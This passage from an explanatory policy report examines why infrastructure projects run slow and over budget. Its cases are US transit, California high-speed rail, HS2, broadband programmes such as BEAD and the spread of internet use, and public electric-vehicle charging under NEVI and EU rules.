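Brooks and Liscow describe their evidence for citizen voice as suggestive. The main federal laws reached every state at about the same time, so there were no unaffected states to compare against. Much else changed in the 1970s, including how governments hired contractors and what engineers considered a safe road. The income and citizen voice explanations also overlap. If wealthier residents use public hearings to get a noise wall, both their income and their voice have contributed to its cost.

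### Overbuilt stations and missing engineers

The Transit Costs Project (2023), a research group at New York University, compared urban rail projects in New York and Boston with others in Italy, Sweden and Turkey, and put more of the blame on the agencies that build them. American costs are among the highest in the world, even though the country builds most of its transit lines at ground level, the cheapest way.

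The researchers traced New York's excess costs to three sources, which *Why U.S. Transit Projects Cost So Much* (Ionescu, 2023) summarises as physical structures, labour, and procurement and soft costs (design and management). Stations in New York and Boston had more staff rooms than foreign stations and extra floors running the full length of the platforms. Engineers also designed each station separately instead of repeating a standard plan. New York used more workers than the job required. On its Second Avenue Subway, outside firms' fees for design and management came to about a fifth of construction costs, compared with 5 to 10 per cent in several cheaper countries.

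These problems can reinforce one another. An agency with few engineers of its own struggles to judge whether a design is extravagant or a contractor's price is fair. It hires consultants but has too few experienced staff to supervise them. Contractors who expect changes and disputes raise their bids.

Evidence from Canada supports the same conclusion. In *Understanding the Drivers of Transit Construction Costs in Canada*, Mok, Crane and colleagues (2025) compared Toronto projects with others around the world and identified four main causes of high costs: design choices, procurement, the handling of risk, and external constraints. Only the last has much to do with project vetoes.

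American builders are also slower, but by less than their costs might suggest. A study by the Eno Center for Transportation found that US transit projects with little tunnelling take about six months longer to construct than similar projects abroad, and those almost entirely underground take nearly a year and a half longer. It also found that construction time and cost are highly correlated, but this does not show that delay causes the high costs, since an overcomplicated station both takes longer to build and costs more. The comparison covers only construction, not the years of planning in which many objections arise.

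Some overbuilding is a response to possible vetoes. An agency may dig a station deeper than necessary so that shopkeepers don't object to a closed street, or pay for a town's new drains so that the town will issue a permit. Skilled staff can work out what such a concession will cost and when refusing it would be cheaper, so a more capable agency spends less on concessions to the same objectors.

### Vetoes and capacity in California and Britain

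Outside organisations have slowed California's railway. In *Pre-Construction Activities for the Merced and Bakersfield Extensions* (2025), the project's inspector general described "persistent delays" in getting agreements with them. According to B2BLocal's account of the review, much of the delay came from utilities and public bodies that had to move pipes, cables and other equipment, and felt little pressure to hurry. But the inspector general also blamed the rail authority, which had few lawyers to review agreements and no clear deadlines for its own staff.

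The authority had made matters worse by starting construction early. In 2018 the California State Auditor found that it had begun building before buying the land, planning how to move utilities or reaching agreements with outside organisations. The early start contributed to $600 million in contract changes. A veto costs more once contractors are waiting on site, so the authority could have avoided some of that expense by securing its approvals first.

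California's high-speed rail authority has asked state legislators for more power over permits and utilities, and for faster court hearings on land purchases. A bill to speed up permits and land purchases died in 2025 after strong opposition from local governments and utilities (CalMatters, 2025). They thus helped to block a change that would have weakened their control over the project. In 2026, only one of the policies the authority wanted became law, according to *California high-speed rail fails to accomplish most of its legislative goals* (Yu, 2026).

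The authority estimates that costs could rise by about 10 per cent if it does not get the reforms it wants. That is a modest figure, given that an agency in its position has good reason to emphasise other people's obstruction. However, it covers only the effect of these reforms and leaves out what earlier disputes have already cost. It is also a poor guide to delay, which the authority blames more directly on the missing reforms.

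Money has been at least as large a problem. California has promised the project $1 billion a year until 2045, but this is too little and arrives too slowly for the construction schedule, according to the Assembly Transportation Committee's *Oversight Hearing on the California High-Speed Rail Project* (2026). The state has also lost $4 billion in federal funding it had counted on. These shortfalls would have slowed construction even if the project had already had every permit.

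HS2 provides a better test of the veto explanation, because its main approval came in one step. The 2017 Act of Parliament gave permission for the whole line and allowed the government to buy land from unwilling owners. HS2's then chairman, Jon Thompson, said in 2024 that the project had still needed 8,276 smaller consents from other public bodies, and complained about a £100 million structure to protect bats. That structure accounts for about 0.1 per cent of the line's expected cost.

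HS2 Ltd, the state-owned company building the railway, has divided the £48.6 billion increase in its planned cost since 2020 into four parts:

| Cause of the increase | Share | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 34% | £16.5 billion |
| Underestimating the work | 32% | £15.6 billion |
| Inefficient delivery | 23% | £11.2 billion |
| Necessary work missing from the original plan | 11% | £5.3 billion |

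No category covers permits or objections, though they could have contributed to any of the last three. The National Audit Office did not audit the calculations. HS2 Ltd's chief executive concluded that construction had begun too soon and that the company was not set up to manage it. It lacked skills in managing contracts and had too few people in its delivery teams.

Other officials had too little expertise to correct HS2 Ltd. The UK government's *Review of implications for the Civil Service and wider public sector* (2026) found that the civil servants overseeing HS2 lacked enough depth in the necessary skills and relied too heavily on consultants. It also criticised the decisions to design for the highest possible speeds and to award large contracts before the designs were ready. In May 2026 ministers lowered the planned speed from 360 to 320 kilometres an hour. HS2 Ltd expects this to save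 £1 billion to £2.5 billion.

The breakdown understates the cost of objections because it starts in 2020. By then politicians had agreed to much of the tunnelling that residents wanted, including a longer tunnel under the Chiltern Hills, so the original budget included the expected cost of that tunnelling. Vetoes may help explain HS2's high initial cost, but weak management better explains why the estimate then doubled.

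The evidence suggests that vetoes contribute more to delay than to cost. Most of the best-documented excess cost in New York and on HS2 came from design, contracts and supervision. Spain and Japan also have courts, elections and landowners who object, yet they have built long networks at much lower cost. But vetoes can delay even competent builders. Japan's planned magnetic-levitation line from Tokyo to Nagoya missed its 2027 opening date after the governor of Shizuoka prefecture refused for years to allow tunnelling that might have drained water from a river.

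These cases cannot show exactly how much of the delay and cost comes from vetoes and how much from weak capacity. The two effects also multiply, since a weak agency handles 80 permits worse than an able one does and would do less damage if it needed only ten.

### What objections protect

Building was cheaper when residents had less say partly because they bore more of the losses, which construction budgets don't include. The US Department of Transportation estimates that building the interstates displaced more than a million people. Economists who studied the freeway revolts, the protests against urban highways, found that city neighbourhoods close to the new roads later lost population relative to those further away.

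Higher spending per mile can therefore be worthwhile. If a noise wall costs $1 million and makes each of 100 nearby homes worth $20,000 more, the road becomes more expensive but society gains a net $1 million. Brooks and Liscow measured the extra spending but did not show how much of it bought such benefits. A right to object also does not ensure that the people who suffer most are protected. Hearings and lawsuits favour residents with time and money, who may push a road or railway towards a poorer district.

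Residents also need a way to complain once construction has started. The California High-Speed Rail Office of the Inspector General's *Allegations of Non-Compliance with Construction Noise Control, Dust Control, Vibration Control* (2026) found that the rail authority had left its contractor to answer complaints without checking whether it did so on time.

Fast, cheap construction can still waste money if nobody can stop a bad line. China's national railway company owes more than 6 trillion yuan (over $800 billion), and some of its high-speed stations have stood unused. But World Bank economists estimated in 2019 that the Chinese network as it stood in 2015 earned an economic return of about 8 per cent a year, so the busy lines seem to have justified their cost, even if later, emptier ones do not. Spain built its high-speed lines at a low price per kilometre, but the economists Ofelia Betancor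 and Gerard Llobet calculated in 2015 that none of the country's main corridors would produce benefits equal to its cost.

People along the route of Britain's HS2 railway could petition Parliament for tunnels, barriers and compensation, but the committees that heard them could not consider whether the country needed the line. The Department for Transport now calculates that if it had known the true cost in 2020, it would have expected benefits of only 30 to 40 pence for each pound spent.

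## Broadband: coverage, price and use

The United Nations' telecommunications agency, ITU (2026), estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76 per cent of the world's population, use the internet in 2026. The share is 93 per cent in high-income countries but 32 per cent in low-income ones, where AI can therefore reach at most about a third of the population.

Most of the 2 billion people offline live within range of a network. ITU estimates that 97 per cent of the world's population can get at least a 3G signal, which is slow but enough for a text conversation with an AI model. Even if everyone outside that range is offline, they account for only about 250 million of the 2 billion.

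### Covered but offline

*The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity 2025*, by the mobile operators' trade body GSMA (2025), divides people who are not online into two groups. The coverage gap is the number of people with no mobile broadband signal, and the usage gap is the number who have a signal but don't use it. GSMA put the usage gap at 3.1 billion people in 2024, while ITU's figures for 2026 imply about 1.75 billion. The estimates differ mainly because GSMA counts people as online only if they use mobile internet on their own device, which leaves out about 710 million people who get online with a shared phone.

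In Africa the usage gap has grown as coverage has spread. The table uses GSMA figures from TelecomLead's *Africa Mobile Internet Usage Gap Widens* and approximate values calculated from them.

| Share of Africa's population | 2015 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| No mobile broadband signal | 41% | 9% |
| Signal, but not using mobile internet | about 45% | 64% |
| Using mobile internet | about 14% | about 27% |

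The share of Africans using mobile internet roughly doubled, but coverage grew much faster.

About 2 billion of the 3.1 billion people in the usage gap have no device that can go online, according to BusinessDay's *Rising smartphone costs in developing nations identified as a major barrier*. When GSMA surveyed people who knew about mobile internet but didn't use it, the most common obstacles were the price of a handset and a lack of literacy and digital skills, as Tech-ish's *Beyond Coverage* (2025) reports. Some also worry about safety or see nothing online that is relevant to them, which can be because little of it is in their language. The survey probably understates the lack of skills and awareness because it leaves out people who have never heard of mobile internet.

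Data is also expensive in the poorest countries. ITU reports that a basic mobile data plan costs 1.2 per cent of average income in the median country but 6.1 per cent in the median least developed country, three times the international target of 2 per cent. Poor households would have to spend an even larger share of their income.

People in the usage gap are in a similar position to Kenyan households that lived near a transformer but could not afford a connection. Cheaper handsets might help most people in the gap, while more masts would not. Many governments tax imported phones, so they have some control over the price.

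### Density among rich countries

Sparse settlement should matter more for fixed broadband, which needs a line to each building. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, publishes comparable subscription figures. The figures below are rounded and date from about 2022.

| Country | People per km² | Fixed broadband subscriptions per 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 530 | 45 |
| Norway | 15 | 45 |
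| Canada | 4 | 42 |
| Sweden | 26 | 40 |
| United States | 37 | 38 |
| Australia | 3 | 35 |

Norway matches South Korea on broadband with about one thirty-fifth of its population density. Canada is ahead of the much denser United States, while Australia, about as sparsely populated as Canada, is behind both. Average density is a poor guide to broadband, as it is to electricity, because people live in clusters.

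Small differences in the table mean little because a household usually needs only one subscription, whatever its size. If every home had one, a country with 2 people per home would have 50 subscriptions per 100 people, and a country with 2.5 would have 40. American households are larger than Swedish ones, so the United States may well have a higher share of its homes connected than Sweden. The countries differ more in the quality of their connections. Around 2022, nearly nine in ten South Korean subscriptions and about eight in ten Swedish ones used fibre, the fastest kind of line, compared with about one in five in the United States. Many Swedish towns had built their own fibre networks.

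In the OECD's charts, broadband subscriptions rise fairly clearly with income per person but only weakly with population density. Sangwon Lee, Mircea Marcu and Seonmi Lee (2011) modelled the spread of fixed broadband in OECD countries and found that density helped to predict it alongside income, education, price and rules that made telephone companies rent their lines to rivals. But the OECD had only about thirty members at the time, too few to separate that many influences reliably, and none of them was a poor country.

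### The wires already in the ground

Early broadband mostly used wires that companies had laid for other services. DSL runs over the telephone network, as ITIF's *How to Bridge the Rural Broadband Gap Once and For All* (2021) explains, and cable companies sent data down their television lines. In a country with both networks, companies could sell broadband in the late 1990s without digging up many streets.

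Nina Czernich, Oliver Falck, Tobias Kretschmer and Ludger Woessmann turned this head start into a model in *Broadband Infrastructure and Economic Growth* (2011). They fitted the logistic curve that Griliches had used for hybrid corn to broadband subscriptions in 25 OECD countries between 1996 and 2007, and let the old networks set its ceiling:

ceiling = *a* + *b* × telephone lines + *c* × cable television subscriptions

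All quantities are per 100 people, and the telephone and cable figures date from before broadband spread. The curve has the same speed and midpoint in every country, so the old networks affect only the ceiling. If one country's ceiling is 30 and another's is 20, they will have 15 and 10 subscriptions per 100 people at the midpoint. The better-wired country adds more subscriptions per 100 people every year, although growth speeds up at the same time in both.

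Czernich and her co-authors found that 10 more broadband subscriptions per 100 people raised annual growth in income per person by 0.9 to 1.5 percentage points. Growing economies also buy more broadband, so the researchers based this estimate only on the part of broadband use that the old networks predicted.

That is a very large effect, which would make a country 9 to 16 per cent richer if it lasted ten years. The method also assumes that the old networks affected growth only through broadband, but a country that was good at building telephone networks may have been good at other things that help an economy grow. The assumption is more plausible, though not proven, because the researchers controlled for fixed differences between countries and found that the old networks did not predict the spread of mobile phones or computers in the same way.

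An old network can be a reason to delay building a new one. German companies spent years getting higher speeds out of copper telephone wires, and only about one in ten German subscriptions used fibre in 2023. Most poorer countries never had many fixed lines to reuse. Mobile networks provided 84 per cent of broadband connections in low- and middle-income countries in 2024, according to GSMA.

### What South Korea's government did

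In 1995 South Korea's government began a publicly funded programme to build a national fibre backbone, the long-distance part of the network. The backbone connected public offices and schools, which gave the network customers from the start. Private companies competed to connect homes. Thrunet started selling broadband over cable in 1998, partly on lines belonging to the state electricity company, and Hanaro Telecom began offering DSL in 1999. Their entry forced Korea Telecom, the former monopoly, to respond.

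The government also gave companies cheap loans to extend their networks. It graded new apartment buildings by the quality of their internet wiring, so developers could advertise a good rating, and it trained millions of people, including housewives and pensioners, to use the internet. The country went from almost no broadband subscribers in 1998 to more than 10 million by late 2002.

Density also helped South Korea, where about half of homes were apartments and one line to a basement could serve a hundred families. The country already had telephone lines to nearly every home, and demand for online games was strong. Because it had so many advantages at once, its success is weak evidence for any single cause. But the government addressed both coverage and use, and training matters as much as fibre when people nearby don't know how to get online.

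### BEAD and the wait for construction

The United States chose a slower route with its Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme, for which Congress provided $42.45 billion in 2021. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency, divides the money among 56 states and territories, which choose companies to build the networks. Most of the dates below come from *Broadband Deployment* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office.

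| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | Congress passes the law |
| 2022 | The telecommunications regulator publishes a map of individual locations |
| June 2023 | NTIA sets each state's share |
| January 2025 | NTIA has approved three final plans |
| June 2025 | NTIA changes the rules and cancels those approvals |
| November 2025 | NTIA begins approving revised plans |
| February 2026 | The first companies receive money |
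| August 2026 | NTIA approves the last plan |

Each state had to list the homes and businesses without adequate service, then let local governments, non-profits and internet companies challenge the list. After ruling on the challenges, the state chose companies and sent NTIA a final plan. States with approved plans have six months to sign contracts and complete environmental and historic reviews before building can start, according to *After four years and many obstacles* (2026). Companies then have about four years to finish building.

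The June 2025 rules removed the programme's preference for fibre and made cost a primary factor in choosing between applications. They also required every state to choose its companies again. Michigan had already run a full selection round with 392 applications (Clark, 2026, *All 56 Federal Broadband Plans Approved. Construction Comes Next*). The three states that already had approved plans had to wait at least 11 months for a second approval.

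The approved plans cover 3.79 million locations for $18.19 billion, an average of about $4,800 each, according to Broadband Breakfast's *With all BEAD Plans Approved* (2026). NTIA estimates that states will spend about $21 billion less on networks than they originally planned. Some of the saving comes from cheaper technology, but the number of eligible homes had also fallen. Companies and other public programmes had connected some of them, and the new rules counted more types of wireless service as adequate, according to the Quello Center's *Phase II Indicators and Methods for the Assessment of BEAD Implementation* (2026). How states may use the leftover money is undecided. Under an executive order, NTIA is supposed to withhold it from states whose AI laws the administration considers too restrictive.

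Nebraska connected its first household under BEAD in May 2026, four and a half years after Congress passed the law. It was one of the program's first connections in any state. The Rural Electrification Administration's lines had reached nearly a million farms in about the same length of time. Stateside's *Broadband Funding Advances, Digital Equity Returns* reports that most states were in or approaching construction by September. BEAD had therefore probably connected only a very small part of its 3.79 million locations by late 2026. In November, states received lists of further homes and businesses for a new round of grants, a process that will take nine months (Neenan 2026, *States Receive BEAD Cleanup Round Locations*).

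### Process, maps and failed bidders

Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson's book *Abundance* (2025) made BEAD a well-known example of a government hindered by its own procedures. The technology journalist Bode (2026) calls this account simplistic, partly because officials first had to remap internet access across the country.

The map explains only part of the delay. NTIA set the states' shares 19 months after the law passed, and the map took much of that time. But after another 19 months it had approved only three of 56 plans, which supports Klein and Thompson's complaint. The 2025 restart added about a year for the states that had finished. It was also the kind of reversal investors fear, because companies had prepared bids under rules the government later withdrew.

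Defenders of the process can point to what happened when coverage data were checked less. Until 2022 the regulator collected the data by census block, so a block could count as served even if only one building in it could get broadband. In 2020 the regulator used these data for the Rural Digital Opportunity Fund (RDOF), which awarded money by reverse auction, in which companies competed to accept the lowest subsidy. *Broadband Boondoggle*, by the campaign group Free Press, a critic of the fund, gives an initial estimate that more than $700 million of the $9.2 billion went to areas that were not rural.

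Many companies that won support from the Rural Digital Opportunity Fund (RDOF) never built their networks. GAO reports that defaults affected 1.98 million of about 5.2 million planned locations, or 38 per cent. For 89 per cent of the affected locations, the companies defaulted before receiving any funding. The main harm was delay, since many homes had to wait for another programme.

Wallsten (2026), in *Already Being Built*, measured the effects of several programmes by comparing subsidised areas with similar areas that got no money from the same programme. The table shows the increase, from mid-2022 to December 2025, in the share of locations that could buy a connection of at least 100 megabits per second, excluding satellite service. Wallsten estimated the effects within matched groups, so they differ slightly from the simple difference between the subsidised and comparison areas.

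| Programme | Increase in subsidised areas | Increase in comparison areas | Effect of the subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RDOF | 49 points | 30 points | 17 points |
| An earlier federal auction, from 2018 | 35 points | 24 points | 10 points |
| Capital Projects Fund | 55 points | 51 points | 3.5 points |
| Wisconsin's state grants | 81 points | 39 points | 43 points |

Most of the new service in the federally subsidised areas would have arrived anyway. The Rural Digital Opportunity Fund (RDOF) brought service forward by only about four months on average across all the locations it subsidised. But 30 per cent of those locations still had no such service at the end of 2025, with or without the subsidy.

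These results don't fully support either side. Bode cites the 2021 pandemic relief law as an example of money that reached people quickly, but that law's Capital Projects Fund had added little by the end of 2025, when some of its projects were still unfinished. Wisconsin ranked applications and awarded its grants in 2022 and 2023. The grants had a large effect within three years, which suggests that a capable office can choose well without taking five years. But this result covers only areas that began with no fast service, where grants had more room to make a difference.

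BEAD's long delay may also have reduced what it can achieve. A third of its locations already have adequate wired or fixed wireless service, according to ACLP's *Updated Analysis Estimates 1.1 Million Locations Could Remain Unfunded After BEAD*. Federal and state administration has caused almost all the delay so far, not landowners or lawsuits. Permits could slow construction next, and The Pew Charitable Trusts (2026) report concern among NTIA staff that federal agencies have too few people to process them on time.

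### Satellites and the density penalty

Like a solar home system, satellite internet costs about the same however far apart the homes are. Starlink, owned by SpaceX, uses thousands of satellites in low orbit, which respond much faster than older satellites in higher orbits. Under the states' draft plans, BEAD would have paid SpaceX and Amazon a combined $1 billion to serve about 22 per cent of locations, or roughly $1,200 per location, compared with about $5,800 for the rest. This comparison slightly favours satellites, because they were already in orbit or due to be launched, whereas a fibre grant pays for a new network that should last for decades.

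Satellite broadband, by contrast, is harder to provide in dense areas, because customers in the same area share a limited amount of capacity and service gets worse as more of them sign up. In late 2024 Starlink stopped accepting new customers in Nairobi and Lagos because it had run out of capacity there. GAO also notes that satellite service may not work under heavy tree cover.

Satellites have made low population density less of a barrier to broadband for remote homes that can pay. Their direct effect on the number of people online worldwide is likely to be smaller, because most people who are offline already have a mobile signal. People who cannot afford a smartphone are unlikely to buy a satellite dish. A school or village could share one, but its users would still need devices and the skills to use them.

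### Fast internet and jobs in Africa

*The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa* (2019), by Jonas Hjort and Jonas Poulsen, studies the effects of faster internet in parts of Africa that already had some access. Undersea cables landed on the continent's coasts around 2010, and each new cable mainly benefited places close to the land network that carried its traffic inland. Using surveys from 12 countries, the paper compares people within 500 metres of that network with people further away, before and after each cable arrived.

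Employment near the network rose 3 to 13 per cent relative to places further away, depending on the survey. Most of the growth was in skilled jobs, but less educated workers also gained, and there was little sign that the jobs had simply moved from unconnected places. In countries with suitable data, more firms opened and existing firms exported more.

The economist David Roodman re-examined the data in a 2024 comment and found most of these results fragile. Many weakened or disappeared when he located the survey respondents differently or changed the 500-metre boundary. Roodman argued that the boundary had no clear technical basis and was more precise than nearly all the location data. Some surveys shift villages' recorded positions by several kilometres to protect privacy, so the researchers could not reliably tell who lived within 500 metres of the network. Fast internet may still have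 created jobs in Africa, but this study is weaker evidence for it than its original results suggested.

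## Public charging for electric vehicles

An investor in a public charger has to guess how many passing cars will be electric, whereas a broadband company can count the homes on a street before it lays a cable. Drivers worry that they will have nowhere to charge an electric car on a long trip. Each side therefore has a reason to wait for the other, in what economists call a two-sided market.

### Two equations and a multiplier

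In a simple model, electric car sales depend on chargers and chargers depend on electric cars:

ln(cars) = *A* + *a* ln(chargers)

ln(chargers) = *B* + *b* ln(cars)

The elasticity *a* is the percentage rise in car sales that follows from 1 per cent more chargers, and *b* is the percentage rise in chargers that follows from 1 per cent more cars. *A* covers everything else that affects sales, such as the price of a car, and *B* everything else that affects chargers, such as the cost of a grid connection. Substituting the second equation into the first gives:

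ln(cars) = (*A* + *aB*) / (1 − *ab*)

Suppose a tax cut would raise sales by 1 per cent if the number of chargers stayed the same, and take illustrative values of 0.8 for *a* and 0.5 for *b*. The extra cars bring 0.5 per cent more chargers, which bring 0.4 per cent more cars, and so on. The total rise in sales is 1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + …, or about 1.67 per cent. In general, the feedback multiplies any initial rise in sales by 1/(1 − *ab*). The total is finite only if *ab* is less than 1. Otherwise each round is at least as large as the last, and a small initial rise could start growth that continues until the market is full.

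Li, Tong and colleagues (2017), in *The Market for Electric Vehicles*, estimated both effects from quarterly data on 353 American metropolitan areas between 2011 and 2013. They found feedback in both directions, but the effect of chargers on car sales was stronger, so *a* is larger than *b*. A federal tax credit of up to $7,500 accounted for about 40 per cent of electric car sales in those years, and feedback accounted for 40 per cent of the credit's effect. In the model, feedback's share of the total effect equals *ab*, so their result implies that *ab* is roughly 0.4 and the multiplier is about 1.67. The long-run multiplier could be higher, because some of the chargers built in response to these car sales may have appeared only after 2013.

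Their result also means that about 60 of every 100 buyers would have bought an electric car without the credit. If all 100 received the full credit, the government paid $18,750 for each additional car. Li and colleagues calculate that spending the same money on charging stations could have been more than twice as effective.

Springel (2021), in *Network Externality and Subsidy Structure in Two-Sided Markets*, found much the same for Norway between 2010 and 2015. A dollar spent on stations led to more than twice as many extra electric car purchases as a dollar spent on lowering car prices. But the advantage reversed as spending rose, because the effect of station subsidies tapered off faster. The equations suggest that this is because the same spending adds proportionally fewer stations where there are already many. If a station costs $50,000, a million dollars doubles the number in a city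 that has 20, but adds only 10 per cent in a city that has 200.

Germany's experience fits this pattern. Remmy (2022), in *Adjustable product attributes, indirect network effects, and subsidy design*, used German data from 2012 to 2018 and found that large purchase subsidies were the best way to increase electric car sales. Charger subsidies therefore seem most useful early on, when there are few chargers.

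### Chargers per car in four countries

The Chinese and American figures below and the Dutch charger total come from the IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026). The other Dutch figures and the Norwegian figures are approximate. "Electric" includes plug-in hybrids, which also have a petrol engine.

| Country | Public charging points, end of 2025 | Electric cars per point | Electric share of new car sales, 2025 |
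|---|---|---|---|
| China | 4.7 million | 10 | nearly 55% |
| United States | 235,000 | 33 | just under 10% |
| Netherlands | 210,000 | 5 to 6 | over half |
| Norway | about 30,000 | over 30 | over 95% |

The Netherlands has almost as many public charging points as the United States, with about a twentieth of the population. Norway and the United States have similar numbers of electric cars per charging point, but they are at opposite ends of the table for electric car sales. This ratio is a poor measure of success because it rises both when a country builds few chargers and when its people buy many electric cars. Norway raised sales directly by exempting electric cars for many years from the heavy taxes it charged on other new cars.

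Electric car sales can also grow faster than the number of public chargers when the cars are cheap enough. In Thailand, where electric cars have cost about the same as petrol cars for two years, the number of electric cars per public charging point rose from 19 to 30 in 2025, according to the IEA.

### Flats, driveways and motorways

Most electric car owners charge at home if they can. Worldwide, they charge at home or work almost 75 per cent of the time and at public fast chargers only 10 per cent. In Norway, 64 per cent of people live in detached or semi-detached houses, and about 90 per cent of electric car owners can charge at home. In China, only 7 per cent of people live in single-family houses. About half of electric car owners there have a home charger, and another third can use a shared one, such as in an apartment car park.

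Density therefore raises both the need for public chargers and the return on them. Suppose 1,000 households live within a short walk of a charger in a district of flats, and 100 live equally close to one in a suburb. In both places, one household in five has an electric car. If half of the owners in flats and a tenth of those in the suburb cannot charge at home, the city charger has 100 potential regular customers and the suburban charger has two.

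People who live in flats pay more to charge, though. Public slow charging can cost up to 150 per cent more than charging at home, according to the IEA's *How important is access to home charging for electric car adoption?* (2026). A driver who used only public fast chargers would spend more than the owner of a petrol car. Public chargers make an electric car practical for people without a driveway, but their higher prices remove some of the financial reason to buy one.

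Sparse settlement is a bigger problem along main roads. A rural station often needs a long line to the nearest suitable substation, sometimes at a higher voltage. The IEA estimates that in the European Union, connecting at 110 kilovolts instead of 30 can add more than €3 million to the cost of a project that needs a new line. A rural station with few customers may still affect electric car sales hundreds of kilometres away, because some city residents will buy an electric car only if they can drive it across the country. The station's owner earns nothing from those sales, so private companies are likely to build too few stations on quiet routes. American and European governments have tried to fill these gaps.

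### The American NEVI programme

The 2021 law that funded the broadband programme BEAD also created the National Electric Vehicle Infrastructure (NEVI) programme, which provides $5 billion over five years for fast chargers, mainly along major roads. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how states receive the money. The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) divides each year's funds among the states using the formula for road funding. Each state submits a plan, then asks the agency to commit funds to specific work, which the agency must do if the work meets federal standards. States must also choose companies to build and run the stations, and each company needs a grid connection. The federal government reimburses the state afterwards.

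FHWA issued its first guidance in February 2022, and all 50 states, Washington DC and Puerto Rico had submitted plans by August. By November 2023, no charger had opened and fewer than half the states had begun taking bids, as Bikales (2023) reported in *Biden’s billions for EV charging has yet to bring a charger online*. The first station opened in Ohio the following month. By April 2025, NEVI and a smaller grant programme together had 384 chargers open to the public, according to GAO's *Electric Vehicle Infrastructure* (2025).

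The Trump administration had frozen NEVI that February. In a letter to the states, FHWA withdrew its guidance, suspended every state's plan and stopped making new funding commitments. The states that sued put the amount withheld at $2.74 billion of the $3.27 billion then available. In June a court ordered the agency to resume the program for 14 states, according to Atlas EV Hub's *NEVI Guidance*. In August FHWA published looser guidance that reduced its review of state plans and, according to the IEA, dropped the requirement for a station every 50 miles.

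In January 2026 the district court ruled that the freeze was unlawful and set it aside. The same month, Congress took back about $504 million from 30 states and territories that had not yet committed all of their first year's money. *Out of Juice?* (Nealer, 2026) estimates that the cut will mean about 3,700 fewer fast-charging ports. Some states had already invited bids for work that the lost money would have funded.

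The National Electric Vehicle Infrastructure (NEVI) program had about 550 ports operating in 19 states by April 2026, less than 1 per cent of the country's fast chargers. All 52 jurisdictions have since won approval for their plans for all five years. Texas had opened 22 stations by October and has awarded $226 million to support 321 stations, so most of NEVI's chargers have yet to open.

FHWA had also approved 12 states as "fully built out" by mid-2026, which lets them spend the rest of their money away from the main corridors. The label is based on charging coverage along those corridors, regardless of who paid for the chargers. North Carolina is one of the 12, yet NCDOT's *Round 1 and Round 2 Awards* lists the state's five first-round NEVI stations as still under construction.

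### Federal rules, state agencies and utilities

A NEVI station needs an approved plan, a contract and a grid connection, largely in that order, so delays add up. Between March 2021 and March 2026, the number of public fast-charging ports in the United States rose from 17,231 to 69,630, but NEVI contributed only a few hundred, according to Inside Climate News' *The Trump Administration Tried to Stop the National EV Charging Program*. Private companies needed grid connections from the same utilities, though often at easier sites, but most did not have to follow NEVI's rules or wait for a state contract. Utilities are therefore unlikely to be the main reason NEVI was so much slower.

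In 2023 states and charging companies mostly blamed federal contracting and performance requirements, Bikales reported. FHWA finalised its technical standards only in February of that year, 15 months after the law passed. Some of NEVI's supporters shared the criticism. A report co-written by Alex Laska of Third Way, a centre-left think tank, blamed government bureaucracy, according to LAist.

The freeze delayed states that wanted to commit new money by four to eleven months, depending on when a court or a newly approved plan released their funds. When it began, more than three years after the law passed, states had committed only about $526 million, or 16 per cent of what was available. Inside Climate News therefore gives the freeze too much weight when it names the legal fight over the programme's money as the main reason more than 95 per cent of it remained unspent.

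All states had to follow the same federal rules, so differences between them point to causes within the states. By the end of 2025 Pennsylvania had received $16.2 million from NEVI and California only $920,000, although California is much larger. Nealer notes that many state transport departments had little or no experience of running charging programmes and had to learn to write contracts for equipment they had never bought. But California had more experience with chargers than almost any other state, so inexperience cannot fully explain the differences. In CleanTechnica's *Faster but not fast enough* (2026), Nate Reagle of the Sierra Club's Pennsylvania branch says that ambition matters more than politics or experience. California also had its own charging programmes, which may have made the federal money less urgent.

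Contracting takes months even in an organised state. Minnesota opened its latest round of applications in August 2026 and expects to announce conditional awards around the new year, according to MnDOT's *National Electric Vehicle Infrastructure Program*. Construction can begin only after the awards are announced.

The evidence on utilities is thinner. The Sierra Club has urged states to involve utility regulators, which suggests that grid connections delay some projects, but there is no national breakdown of how many months they add. Grid connections become a bigger constraint once a country has built many chargers. The Netherlands has one of Europe's densest charging networks, and its local grids are now so full that they limit new connections. In the most constrained parts of Europe, firms that want to charge electric lorries or buses at their depots could wait up to 15 years for a grid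 connection, according to the IEA.

### Binding targets in Europe

The European Union's Alternative Fuels Infrastructure Regulation requires member states to ensure that major highways have a fast-charging station of at least 150 kilowatts every 60 kilometres. Governments can decide how to meet this requirement, and the EU also offers grants. The regulation also requires 1.3 kilowatts of public charging capacity for each battery-electric car and 0.8 kilowatts for each plug-in hybrid.

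The EU as a whole easily meets the capacity target, with about 3 kilowatts per electric car at the end of 2025, twice the American figure. But each country has to comply separately, so a surplus in the Netherlands does not offset a shortage elsewhere. Totals are an even poorer guide to compliance with the distance rule, since a country can have thousands of chargers in its cities and still leave a 100-kilometre gap on a motorway. The number of ultra-fast points in the EU rose by 30 per cent in 2025, but electric car sales were also growing quickly, so the increase cannot all be due to the regulation.

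The European targets are harder to reverse than NEVI was. The European Parliament and a large majority of national governments must agree to any change, whereas one letter from an American agency immediately stopped new NEVI commitments. American law also limited the agency, but the final judgment against it came almost a year later. Companies therefore have more reason to trust the European targets.

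### Broken and idle chargers

Some of the requirements that slowed NEVI were a response to chargers that did not work. In 2022 David Rempel and colleagues tested 657 fast-charging points at public stations in the San Francisco Bay Area and found that only about 72 per cent worked. NEVI requires each port to work more than 97 per cent of the time and requires operators to report data on failures. These rules take effort to follow, but a broken charger on a remote road can leave a driver stranded.

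China had a similar problem with early subsidies that paid companies for installing chargers. Some companies put them where few people drove, or neglected them once they had the money. Many local governments later tied payments to the amount of electricity sold, which gave operators a reason to choose busy sites and keep the chargers working.

Light use is normal even in a successful network. Europe's public chargers are in use about 10 per cent of the time, and the IEA expects this to reach 15 per cent by 2035. A reporter from Inside Climate News visited NEVI's first station in 2023 and again in 2026, and found nobody charging either time. On the 2026 visit, a couple were using a larger station nearby that does not appear among NEVI's recipients. Two visits are weak evidence, but public money probably adds less where a private company has built a station nearby.

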